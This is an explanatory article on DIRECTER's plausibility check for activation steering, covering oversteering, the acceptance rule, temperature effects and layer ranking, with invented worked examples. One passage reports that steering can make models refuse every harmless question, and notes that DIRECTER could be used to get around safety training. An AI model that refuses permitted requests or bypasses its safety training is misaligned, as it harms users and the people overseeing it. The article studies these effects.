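# Plausibility-guided decoding: accepting or weakening a steered next-token distribution

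## What is a steered next-token distribution, and how does steering go too far?

Activation steering alters a language model's internal state to push it toward a wanted behaviour, such as obeying a formatting rule, but too much steering produces wrong or garbled text. Plausibility-guided decoding is a method for keeping the output sensible during steering. At each step, it compares the model's predictions with and without steering, and keeps the steered prediction only if its most likely word was already reasonably likely without steering. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduced the term as part of a steering method called DIRECTER.

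### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p(i) = exp(logit of i) / Σ exp(logit of j), summed over every token j

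Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding a fixed amount to one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by a fixed factor, and some kinds of steering do roughly this.

The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities a language model assigns to every possible next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes a new distribution, so a bad token remains in the text and influences everything after it. Under greedy decoding, steering affects the choice at a given step only if it changes which token is most likely, whereas under sampling any shift in the probabilities can change the text.

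A language model computes logits from the text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in most of Kang and Kim's experiments, has 32. Each position in the text has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. The layer computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for each token in the text. It scores how well each key matches the query by taking their dot product and dividing it by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values using those weights. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads.

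The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Processing the prompt fills the cache, and each new token then adds its own key and value at every layer.

### Three ways to steer

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Given the same text so far, the model produces the unsteered next-token distribution, p, without this change and the steered distribution, p̃, with it. Steering strength is the size of the change, though how size is defined depends on the method.

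The most common steering method adds a vector to the model's hidden states. This steering vector v is usually the average hidden state at one layer over texts that show some trait, minus the average at that layer over texts that do not (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*). Steering replaces each hidden state h with h + αv, where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes away from the trait.

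That recipe needs a collection of examples for each trait, which is awkward when the goal is to make a model follow whatever the user has just asked for. A more direct method is to increase the share of attention that goes to the instruction span, the prompt tokens that state the instruction. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PASTA, which multiplies the attention weight on every token outside the span by 0.01 and then rescales all the weights to sum to one again. If the instruction had 10% of a head's attention before, it has about 92% afterwards. PASTA applies this only in selected heads, which are found by trying every head on labelled examples, 1,000 per task in the original work.

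SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025), is gentler because it intervenes only in heads where the instruction's share of attention is below a set target. In those heads, across all layers, it adds the logarithm of (target share ÷ current share) to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. With a current share of 10% and a target of 30%, this triples the instruction's weight before rescaling, but its final share is 25%, so the method meets the target only approximately.

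DIRECTER works on the KV cache instead. In a chosen set of layers, it multiplies the stored keys of the instruction span by a constant, which was 100 in Kang and Kim's experiments. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so the instruction tokens' scores also grow a hundredfold. After softmax, a token with a clearly positive score then receives nearly all of a head's attention, and one with a negative score receives almost none. Consistent with this, Kang and Kim found that as they raised the constant, its effect on the model's internal representations levelled off almost at once, so it behaved like an on/off switch. Changing the number of altered layers gave a smooth range of effects, so steering strength in DIRECTER means the number of layers altered.

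### Oversteering in numbers

Oversteering is steering so strong that task accuracy or text quality falls. To measure it, Kang and Kim took grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard collection, and told the model to answer in JSON, a rigid text format, with one field for the worked solution and one for the final number. They scored format accuracy, which requires the whole output to fit the JSON pattern with nothing extra around it, and task accuracy, which requires a correct final number. The steering emphasised only the formatting instruction, not the maths problem.

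| Method | Format accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, recommended setting | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, tuned by Kang and Kim | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, recommended setting | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, tuned by Kang and Kim | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Worked examples in the prompt, no steering | 98.9% | 87.1% |

At the recommended settings, both methods made the format nearly perfect, but the model got more than half of the problems wrong. In the last row, a model that saw a few worked examples in its prompt matched the format just as well and solved more problems than before, so something about the steering, rather than writing in JSON, hurt the arithmetic.

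Some of these comparisons are unfair to the older methods. Kang and Kim chose PASTA's heads with 10 examples where the original work used 1,000 per task, and they wrote their own version of SpotLight because they could not find public code. They also treat a target share of 30% as SpotLight's recommended setting. Venkateswaran and Contractor use 30% in their worked illustration, but their experiments include targets as low as 10%, the value Kang and Kim reached by tuning. The tuned rows are the fairer comparison, and they still show a loss of 20 points for PASTA and 4 for SpotLight.

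The two teams also disagree about IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". Venkateswaran and Contractor found that accuracy stayed fairly stable as they varied the target. Kang and Kim found that a target of 30% cut the share of prompts where the model followed every instruction from 73.5% to 59.7%. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B follows every instruction in 42% of prompts in Venkateswaran and Contractor's results and 73.5% in Kang and Kim's. The two set-ups therefore differ in more than the steering, which makes it hard to say who is right.

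Oversteering is not specific to Kang and Kim's versions of the methods, since the inventors of both had already reported it. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to name a person's occupation in JSON. PASTA raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share with the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The result varied with the wording and the model. With a rephrased instruction, GPT-J reached 77.5% valid JSON and 68.1% with the right occupation, and LLaMA-7B improved on both measures under the original wording. Steering more heads made the model follow the instruction more closely until output quality began to drop, and Zhang and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 heads as a compromise. Steering every head in LLaMA-7B gave worse results on the JSON task than no steering.

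SpotLight fails differently when the instruction is about safety. Venkateswaran and Contractor told models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, including those with alarming wording, such as how to "blow up" on social media. Higher targets produced more correct refusals but also more refusals of harmless questions. On the same test, PASTA made two of the models refuse every harmless question. At an extreme target, SpotLight's output stopped making sense.

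Kang and Kim give an example of how too much emphasis can make a response fail. The prompt asked for a blog post about public transport and told the model to begin by repeating the request word for word. Under PASTA, the model responded only with "First repeat the sentence above word for word without change." It copied the instruction instead of following it, and did not write the blog post.

### Why a token's probability can rise and then fall

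It would be natural to expect that more steering toward a trait makes every token associated with that trait more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model, this is false for most tokens. Their model treats the logits as a linear function of the hidden state. Adding αv to the hidden state therefore adds an amount proportional to α to each logit, and the steered distribution is

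p̃(z) = p(z) · exp(α·M(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(α·M(z′)), summed over every token z′

M(z) measures how strongly token z is associated with the trait. It is the average log-probability of z after the texts that show the trait, minus the average after the texts that do not.

So each token gets a multiplier, and then all of them share out a total of 100%. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the current steered distribution. That average climbs as strength grows, because probability keeps moving to the tokens with the highest M. Sooner or later it overtakes all but the very top ones, and from then on their probability falls. Take some invented numbers for steering toward joy, with a vocabulary of three tokens:

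| Strength α | "fine" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "ecstatic" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | under 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 4 | under 1% | 14% | 86% |

The probability of "happy", a suitable token for a joyful text, peaks a little before strength 2, then falls as probability shifts to the most extreme token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this shape a bump. They also show that tokens unrelated to the trait peak at lower strengths than related ones, which leaves a range of strengths where steering favours the trait but the distribution hasn't collapsed onto a handful of tokens.

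That range depends on the context, so a strength that overrides the unsteered prediction in one place can be too weak to change the top token in another. Suppose that at another point in the text the unsteered probabilities of the same three tokens are 99%, 0.9% and 0.1%. At strength 2, "fine" is still the most likely token, with 53%, compared with 9% in the table. The probability of "happy" now peaks at a strength of about 2.5.

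The proof makes the strong assumptions that each context involves a single concept, that each concept is a fixed set of tokens, and that the model has learned its training data perfectly. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found the bumps when they measured next-token probabilities in eleven real language models of various sizes. They also derive what happens in real models at very large strengths. A transformer, the standard design for language models, rescales the hidden state before it computes the logits, so as α grows, the prompt's contribution shrinks toward zero and the prediction comes to depend on the steering vector alone. At a strength of 200, steering toward joy put tokens like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the ten most likely.

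All of this applies to added vectors. The formula does not carry over to PASTA, SpotLight and key scaling, because they act on attention, which affects the logits less directly. But these methods fail in a similar way. When the steered signal is strong enough, the rest of the prompt no longer affects the output.

The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues also covers weak steering. When the steering strength α is near zero, cross-entropy (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) on the data the model had learned rises with the square of α, whether α is positive or negative. Any steering therefore makes the average prediction worse, but a small amount makes it only slightly worse.

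### Side effects across many methods

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) examines the problem beyond a few instruction-following tests. It introduces an evaluation suite called SteerScope and uses it to test 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2 model. The 23 include prompting and fine-tuning for comparison, but not PASTA, SpotLight or DIRECTER. Most of the methods steer toward a concept. An automated judge scores how clearly the output expresses the concept, from 0 to 2, and eleven other metrics measure what else changed, including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and the refusal of harmless requests. The composite side effect is the average loss across those eleven metrics, with each loss expressed as a fraction of its metric's scale.

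For methods with adjustable strength, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. One of the strongest methods, A-PSR, learns a steering direction and a gate that varies the strength from token to token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12, which is an average loss of 11 to 12 percentage points per metric. Yang and colleagues also tested prompting. They had another language model write a short instruction for each concept and put it before the request. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects.

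The result may depend on how the composite score weights its metrics, so Yang and colleagues recomputed the score with a million random weightings. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When nearly all the weight fell on a few metrics, the figure dropped to 89% and 92%, so someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage could reasonably prefer a steering method.

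Weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to its target. On the smaller model, several methods raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the gains vanished or turned into losses when Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction. These gains are consistent with the theorem that steering always worsens cross-entropy, because the theorem is about the average over everything the model has learned, and one benchmark can improve while that average gets worse.

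The suite also shows that a steering strength chosen on one kind of text can do more damage on another. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the intended effect mostly survived. The loss of relevance to the user's request grew for 11 of the 13 methods, and the loss of fluency grew for 9. With the simplest method, which adds the difference between two averages, the gain in concept expression stayed at 0.31 points while the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58 on a two-point scale.

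### One strength for every step

Smaller shifts than a change of language happen within a single answer. In the maths task, the formatting instruction matters most at the opening brace, the field names and the closing brace. In between, the model has to write out a calculation using the numbers in the problem. Those numbers sit outside the instruction span, so they lose attention whenever the instruction gains it. A steering strength sufficient to force the opening brace still applies twenty tokens later, when the next token should be a digit. This probably explains a good part of why PASTA and SpotLight could fix the format but ruin the arithmetic in the same answers, although Kang and Kim did not trace the errors to particular steps.

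They tested whether a fixed strength would work by steering 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on IFEval, keeping the number constant throughout each answer. The lowest settings did slightly better than no steering, but accuracy fell steeply at higher ones. Every fixed setting did worse than choosing the strength afresh at each step. Tuning can find the best fixed setting for a given benchmark, as it did for SpotLight's target share, but that setting still applies the same strength to steps that need different amounts of steering, including steps that need none.

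## How does the check decide whether a steered distribution is plausible?

DIRECTER, which Kang and Kim presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, avoids a fixed strength by trying the steering afresh at each step and testing the result before using it. The model runs once without steering to get p, and again with steering to get p̃. (DIRECTER skips the second run when steering could make no difference.) The plausibility check then works like this:

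1. Find the most likely token in p, and call it u.
2. Find the most likely token in p̃, and call it s.
3. Look up the unsteered probability of both tokens, p(u) and p(s).
4. Accept p̃ if p(s) ≥ β · p(u), and otherwise reject it.

The plausibility threshold β is a number from 0 to 1, and Kang and Kim set it to 0.5 in all their main experiments. At that setting, the token chosen with steering must be at least half as probable under the unsteered distribution p as the token chosen without steering. If the check fails, DIRECTER weakens the steering and tries again. If no attempt passes, it uses p.

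Both numbers in the comparison come from p, the unsteered distribution. The steered distribution only determines which token s is, so it does not matter whether steering gave that token 35% or 99.9%. This is sensible because oversteering can give a bad token a very high probability. In the earlier joy example, the highest strength gave "ecstatic" 86%, although its unsteered probability was 1%. A test that used the 86% would favour the strongest steering. The check instead compares the 1% with half of the 90% that p gave "fine", and rejects "ecstatic".

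### An instruction to write in capitals

Suppose the prompt asks for some company names and tells the model to answer in capital letters. These are invented unsteered probabilities for the first token, with the remaining 0.18 spread thinly over the rest of the vocabulary:

| Token | Unsteered probability | Share of the top probability | Result at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.40 | 100% | passes |
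| "THE" | 0.25 | 62.5% | passes |
| "Here" | 0.15 | 37.5% | fails |
| "ALL" | 0.02 | 5% | fails |

The cut-off is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. If steering makes "THE" the most likely token, the check accepts the steered distribution and greedy decoding writes "THE". Without steering, greedy decoding would have written "The" and broken the instruction on the first word.

Stronger steering might make "ALL" the most likely token instead, perhaps because the model has started to copy the instruction ("all capital letters"), as it did under PASTA with the blog post. The check rejects "ALL" because 0.02 is below 0.20. It would also reject "ALL" if the model had been about to write "ALL OF THESE NAMES ARE AVAILABLE", which is a good answer.

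Kang and Kim show a real response to an instruction like this one, for a company that analyses public transport fares. SpotLight began its list in capitals, then switched to mixed case with "Fareview" and repeated "Fare Tracker". When they added the check and lowered SpotLight's target share of attention after each rejection, the answer stayed in capitals and explained the names. This is one example they picked, and they do not give its token probabilities.

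The check tests only the top token of the steered distribution but accepts the whole distribution if that token passes. This is enough for greedy decoding, which Kang and Kim used throughout, because greedy decoding always picks the top token. Sampling can also pick tokens the check hasn't tested. For example, if p̃ gives "THE" 60% and "ALL" 30%, the check accepts p̃ based on "THE" alone, and the model then writes "ALL" 30% of the time.

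### The same test in logits

Softmax divides by the same sum for u and s, so the sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

p(s) / p(u) = exp(logit of s − logit of u)

Taking logarithms turns the acceptance rule into a limit on the gap between two unsteered logits:

logit of u − logit of s ≤ ln(1/β)

At β = 0.5 the limit is 0.69. In the capitals example the gap is 0.47 for "THE", 0.98 for "Here" and 3.00 for "ALL", so the results are the same as before. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proved this equivalence for contrastive decoding, the method from which Kang and Kim took the threshold. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also states the threshold in both forms. Both papers call the threshold α and use β for something else. The last formula in O'Brien and Lewis's proof has 1/α where it should have α, which would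 exclude every token if taken literally.

β is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If the unsteered model had to choose between u and s alone, s would need a probability of at least β/(1 + β) to pass.

| β | Largest logit gap that passes | Smallest chance of s against u alone | Top probability above which only u can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 23% | 77% |
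| 0.5 | 0.69 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 41% | 59% |

The last column follows from probabilities summing to one. If u has probability p(u), no other token can have more than 1 − p(u), which is less than β · p(u) whenever p(u) is above 1/(1 + β). So at β = 0.5, steering cannot change the greedy choice, whatever its strength, if the unsteered model gives that token more than two-thirds probability.

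Kang and Kim describe the check as accepting a steered distribution that "does not deviate excessively" from the original, but the rule measures something narrower than the overall difference between the two distributions. If steering raises "THE" from 25% to 99.9%, the distribution changes greatly, yet it passes the check. At a step where probability is spread over many tokens, the top token might have 2.0% and another 0.9%. If steering moves them to 1.4% and 1.5%, the distribution barely changes, but it fails because the new top token's original probability, 0.9%, is less than half of 2.0%. A test of overall difference could easily give the opposite answer in both cases.

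### Temperature changes the test

Software that samples from a model usually divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. Dividing the logits also divides the gap between them, so if the check uses these adjusted probabilities, the test becomes

logit of u − logit of s ≤ T · ln(1/β)

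where the logits are the original ones. This is the same as running the check at temperature 1 with β raised to the power T. At T = 2, a β of 0.5 acts like 0.25, and "Here" now passes in the capitals example. At T = 0.5 it acts like 0.71, and "THE" fails. To keep the original test while reading probabilities at temperature T, one would have to set the threshold to β^(1/T), as O'Brien and Lewis also show.

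Temperature has a large effect at settings people use for creative writing. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives next-token probabilities for a fantasy story that breaks off at "The battle that ensued". At temperature 1, "was" has a probability of 70.3% and "lasted" has 9.5%. At temperature 3, the probabilities are 11.9% and 6.1%. If steering led to "lasted", that token would have 14% of the top probability at temperature 1 and 51% at temperature 3. With β = 0.5, it would fail the check at temperature 1 and pass at temperature 3, even though the model and the text are the same.

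Nguyen and colleagues present min-p, a sampling method that draws only from tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. Min-p uses the same kind of threshold as the plausibility check, but without steering. Standard implementations apply it after temperature scaling, so a plausibility check built from that code loosens as the temperature rises. Kang and Kim compute p from the unadjusted logits, so their β of 0.5 refers to temperature 1. In software that adjusts the logits first, the problem remains even with greedy decoding, because temperature can change whether the top token passes the check without changing which token is on top.

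Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, argue that cut-offs like this mix up how varied the choice among good tokens is with how many bad tokens get in. Their rule sorts the logits, takes the drop from each token to the next, divides it by the token's rank and by the full range of the logits, and cuts where the result is largest. Temperature scales the drops and the range equally, so it doesn't affect where the cut falls. In the capitals example, if "ALL" is the fourth most likely token, the cut comes after "Here", and "Here" would count as plausible. A simpler remedy for a steering check is to run the test at temperature 1 and apply the temperature afterwards.

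### Why the cut-off is a share of the top probability

A fixed cut-off would be simpler still. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) defined one such sampling method, ε-sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is above a constant ε. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) writes ε-sampling and min-p in the same notation. The main difference between the formulas is that min-p multiplies its constant by the top probability.

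Scaling the cut-off by the top token's probability matters when the model's confidence varies. For example, the top token might have probability 0.95 at a confident step and 0.10 at an open one. A fixed cut-off of 0.20 would be harmless at the confident step but would reject every token at the open one. Lowering it to 0.04 would fix the open step, but at the confident step a token with probability 0.045 would now pass, even though the top token is 21 times as likely. With β = 0.5, the scaled cut-off is 0.475 at the confident step and 0.05 at the open one.

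Real distributions vary even more than this. Hewitt and colleagues found that after the single word "The", top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, kept more than ten thousand possible words with GPT-2. A fixed cut-off would have to be impractically small to allow that many. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, motivate their threshold with an example at the other extreme. Their tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" the model gives "orn" a probability of close to 0.99. Even at their much looser setting of β = 0.1, no other token can qualify.

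But the check is just as strict where other words would have been fine. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. Hewitt and colleagues argue that "was" and "'s" should stay available too, because a token with a substantial probability of its own should be kept however probable the top token is. A relative threshold breaks that principle here, because the cut-off is 0.48 at β = 0.5 and 0.096 at β = 0.1, while all the other tokens together have only 0.04. For steering, it matters whether the top token is so probable because of spelling, as with "unic", or because of habit, as with "My name". It might be reasonable for an instruction to override a habit, but p(u) doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

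There is less evidence for the relative cut-off than the argument for it might suggest. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared min-p with a fixed cut-off of 0.05 on a half-billion-parameter model, taking the majority answer from eight samples. On grade-school maths, min-p scored 38.7% and the fixed cut-off 39.2%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, they scored 30.6% and 30.4%. These experiments tested sampling on problems with definite answers, which may have few steps with as many plausible next tokens as the one after "The". Kang and Kim compared their rule with tests of the whole distribution but not with a fixed cut-off, so only the reasoning above supports its advantage over a fixed cut-off in steering.

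### How many tokens can qualify

The plausible set is every token that could pass, meaning every token with an unsteered probability of at least β · p(u). Suppose there are N of them. Together they have a probability of at least N · β · p(u), which cannot be more than 1, so

N ≤ 1 / (β · p(u))

The bound becomes slightly tighter if we count the top token at its full probability instead of at the cut-off. Then p(u) + (N − 1) · β · p(u) ≤ 1, which gives N ≤ 1 + (1 − p(u)) / (β · p(u)). At β = 0.5 the limits are:

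| Top probability | Cut-off | Simple bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 200 | 199 |

So the check allows only one token at a confident step and possibly hundreds at a very open one. These are upper limits, and the actual number is often lower. In the capitals example, the top probability is 0.40 and only two tokens qualify.

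How close a step comes to its ceiling depends on the rest of the distribution, which does not affect the threshold. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) makes this criticism of min-p with two distributions that share the same top probability. One has a long run of unlikely tokens and the other has several likely tokens just under the cut-off, but min-p treats them alike. The same objection applies to the plausibility check. Suppose "The" has probability 0.40 and three other tokens have 0.19 each. Together the three are more likely than "The", but at β = 0.5 the threshold is 0.20, so all three fail.

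### Edge cases

At β = 0 the condition is p(s) ≥ 0, which is always true, so the check accepts every steered distribution. DIRECTER then becomes ordinary steering of all layers at every step, which is the setting where fixed-strength steering did so badly on IFEval.

At β = 1, the steered choice must be as likely as the unsteered top token, so it must be that token or one tied with it. Apart from ties, greedy decoding then produces the unsteered text. Sampling might produce different text, because a steered distribution with the same top token can pass the check and still give the other tokens different probabilities.

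When steering leaves the top token unchanged, the check passes for every β from 0 to 1, because βp(u) is never greater than p(u). Under greedy decoding, accepting the steered distribution in this case doesn't change the token written. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how often steering altered the text.

A token exactly at the cut-off passes, because the rule uses "at least". In the joy example, "fine" had 90% and "happy" had 9%, so "happy" would just pass at β = 0.1. Exact ties between logits are more common than one might expect, because many models compute logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. That spacing is large relative to a limit of 0.69, so rounding will sometimes determine whether a token near the cut-off passes.

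### Plausible to the unsteered model

A token that passes the check is "plausible" only in the sense that the unsteered model gave it a fair amount of probability at that point.

A plausible token need not be true. Suppose the unsteered model gives a popular misconception a probability of 0.50 and the correct answer 0.20. At β = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.25, so the check would accept the misconception and reject the correct answer, even if steering had brought the correct answer to the top. Li, Su and colleagues measured how well probability tracks correctness by feeding models reference solutions and recording where the actual next token ranked. For one small model, when the top token had a probability above 80%, it matched the reference 90.7% of the time, and the second-ranked token matched 3.9% of the time. Accuracy fell as the top probability fell, in models of every size they tried. The measure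 is harsh, since it counts a correct solution in different words as a mismatch, but the results still suggest a weakness in a relative threshold, which admits the most tokens at the steps where the model's ranking is least reliable.

The check also doesn't assess safety. Suppose a model is steered to follow a harmful instruction. If the unsteered model gives a probability of 0.90 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.04 to one that begins an agreement, the steering fails the check. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30, it passes. The result depends entirely on how strongly the unsteered model favored refusal. Kang and Kim acknowledge in their ethics statement that DIRECTER prioritizes following instructions over judging whether they are ethical, and that people could use it to get around safety training.

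They also used it in the other direction. One test added and emphasised an instruction to refuse risky requests politely, and the share of 660 prompts handled correctly rose from 59.9% to 63.3% at β = 0.5. In another, the emphasised instruction favoured reliable information, and the share of 210 misleading prompts in which the model corrected the error rose from 94.3% to 96.7%. Both tests used the same check, so the push toward refusal or accuracy must have come from the instruction.

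Finally, a token can pass the check without following the instruction. In the capitals example, "The" passes at any β, while "ALL", which is in capitals, fails. The unsteered model also has the instruction in its prompt, which is presumably why "THE" starts with a probability as high as 0.25. If the instruction had affected the model so little that "THE" had a probability of only 0.05, the check would have blocked "THE" when steering was most needed.

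## What happens when the steered distribution fails the check?

When a steered distribution fails the plausibility check, DIRECTER steers fewer layers and tests the result again. In a model with 32 layers, the first attempt at each step steers all 32. After each failure, DIRECTER keeps only the more sensitive half of the steered layers, where steering changes the model's internal state most. Successive attempts steer 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 layers. If the single-layer attempt also fails, DIRECTER uses the unsteered distribution p for that token.

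For one token, the loop looks like this:

```
p = unsteered distribution
u = most likely token in p
k = 32
while k ≥ 1:
    p̃ = distribution with the k most sensitive layers steered
    s = most likely token in p̃
    if p(s) ≥ β · p(u):
        use p̃ and stop
    k = k / 2, rounded down
use p
```

The pseudocode leaves out the skip test, which avoids the loop at steps where steering could not change the top token and still pass.

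DIRECTER computes p once per step, so the cut-off β · p(u) is the same for every attempt. Each attempt steers half as many layers as the previous one, rounded down, so a 28-layer model would steer 28, 14, 7, 3 and then 1. A model with L layers gets at most ⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1 attempts, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Halving puts most attempts at low strengths, with four of the six steering eight layers or fewer. This fits the results for fixed strengths on IFEval, where steering a few layers helped slightly and steering many did a lot of harm. Removing one layer at a time would give finer control but could take 32 attempts for a single token.

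### Tracing two tokens through the loop

In the capitals example, "The" has an unsteered probability of 0.40, so the cut-off at β = 0.5 is 0.20. Suppose the attempts go as follows, with invented steered probabilities:

| Layers steered | Top steered token | Its steered probability | Its unsteered probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | "ALL" | 0.90 | 0.02 | fails |
| 16 | "ALL" | 0.55 | 0.02 | fails |
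| 8 | "THE" | 0.60 | 0.25 | passes |

With 32 or 16 layers steered, the model starts to copy "all capital letters" from the instruction. With eight, "THE" is the most likely token and passes the check, so the loop stops and greedy decoding writes "THE". The loop accepts the first distribution that passes, so it does not try 12 layers, which might also have passed, or four, which might have given a better token.

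The next example ends in fallback. The model is answering a maths problem in JSON and has just opened a field that the formatting instruction describes as a "step-by-step solution". Without steering, "She" has a probability of 0.42 and "First" has 0.30, so the cut-off is 0.21. Steering 32, 16 or 8 layers makes "step" the top token, but its unsteered probability is 0.01. Steering 4, 2 or 1 layers makes a closing quotation mark the top token, which would leave the field empty. Its unsteered probability is 0.02, so all six attempts fail. Half of one layer rounds down to zero, so the loop ends and the model writes "She" from p.

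"First" would have passed the check, but it was not the top token on any attempt, and the loop tests only top tokens. It does not search the plausible set for the token that steering favours most.

Full fallback is probably uncommon, because it happens only if the top token is still implausible when just one layer is steered. More likely, the top token becomes "She" again at some lower steering strength. That distribution passes the check, and greedy decoding writes "She", as it would have after full fallback.

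### How DIRECTER ranks the layers

The order of the layers makes no difference to the first attempt, which steers all of them. From the second attempt on, it determines which layers stay. Kang and Kim compute the order once, after the model has processed the prompt and before it writes anything, and then use it for the whole answer:

1. Run the model without steering. At every layer, record the hidden states that go into attention and the output that comes out.
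2. Multiply the instruction's keys by the scaling factor in one layer only, run the model again and record the same quantities.
3. Measure how far they moved, and average over all the layers.
4. Do the same for every other layer, then sort the layers from the largest average to the smallest.

The change at layer j from steering layer ℓ is

D_j(ℓ) = [dist(x_j, y_j′) − dist(x_j, y_j)] + [dist(x_j′, y_j) − dist(x_j, y_j)]

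and the sensitivity of layer ℓ is the average of these changes:

Sensitivity(ℓ) = (1/L) · Σ D_j(ℓ), summed over j from 1 to L

The symbols mean:

- L is the number of layers, ℓ is the steered layer, and j is the layer at which the change is measured.
- x_j is the input to attention at layer j without steering. y_j is the output of attention there, before the layer adds it back to the hidden state.
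- x_j′ and y_j′ are the same input and output with steering in layer ℓ.
- dist is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.

The first bracket measures the direct effect, a change in attention's output, and the second measures the propagated effect, a change in its input. Suppose a layer's input and output are 0.60 apart without steering. If the steered output is 0.75 from the unsteered input, and the steered input is 0.65 from the unsteered output, then D is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

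Steering layer 10 cannot affect layers 1 to 9, because the model computes them first, so D is zero there. At layer 10 the input is unchanged, so only the direct effect contributes. From layer 11 up, both brackets contribute. The name "direct" fits only layer 10, since in later layers the attention output changes only because the input did.

The distances that the formula subtracts are the same whichever layer DIRECTER steers, so they don't affect the ranking. In practice, Kang and Kim drop them and rank the layers by the sum of dist(x_j, y_j′) + dist(x_j′, y_j).

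DIRECTER uses cosine distance because scaling the keys mainly moves attention from some tokens to others. Attention then outputs a different mixture of the values, which changes the output's direction more than its length. The idea comes from work on KV cache compression, which treats layers whose output closely resembles their input as less important. DIRECTER instead selects the layers where steering causes the largest shift.

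Comparing inputs with outputs measures a change only indirectly. The output of attention could change to a new direction at the same angle to the input, and the direct effect would be zero. The distance between y_j and y_j′ would reflect this change, but Kang and Kim got lower accuracy when they ranked layers by that distance. They acknowledge that their measure lacks a formal theoretical basis. It also scores layers one at a time, although the loop steers them in groups.

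A larger limitation is that sensitivity measures how much steering a layer changes the model, not whether the change helps it follow the instruction. Unlike PASTA's choice of heads, the ranking uses no labelled examples, so a layer could rank first because steering it does the most damage, which the plausibility check would then have to detect.

The ranking doesn't simply follow the order of the layers, even though steering layer 1 can disturb all 32 and steering layer 32 can disturb only itself. On IFEval, and on LIFBench, a benchmark of instructions about long lists and documents, the most sensitive layers tended to be early or in the middle. On the maths problems in JSON, they were at both ends of the model, with the late layers ranking especially high. Kang and Kim suspect complicated interactions between layers, and they give the difference between tasks as a reason to rank the layers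 afresh instead of using a fixed list.

DIRECTER drops the least sensitive layers first so that the weaker attempts can still change the token. In the opposite order, the last attempts would steer only layers where steering does little. Kang and Kim found that this often left the token unchanged, so the output defaulted to the unsteered prediction. Their order likely has a drawback too. The first halving removes the 16 least sensitive layers, so the second attempt may resemble the first and fail for the same reason, as "ALL" did in the capitals example.

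### Why strength depends on the number of layers

The loop weakens the steering by applying it to fewer of the 32 layers, rather than by lowering the factor that multiplies the instruction's keys. Kang and Kim leave that factor at 100 throughout because it works almost like an on/off switch.

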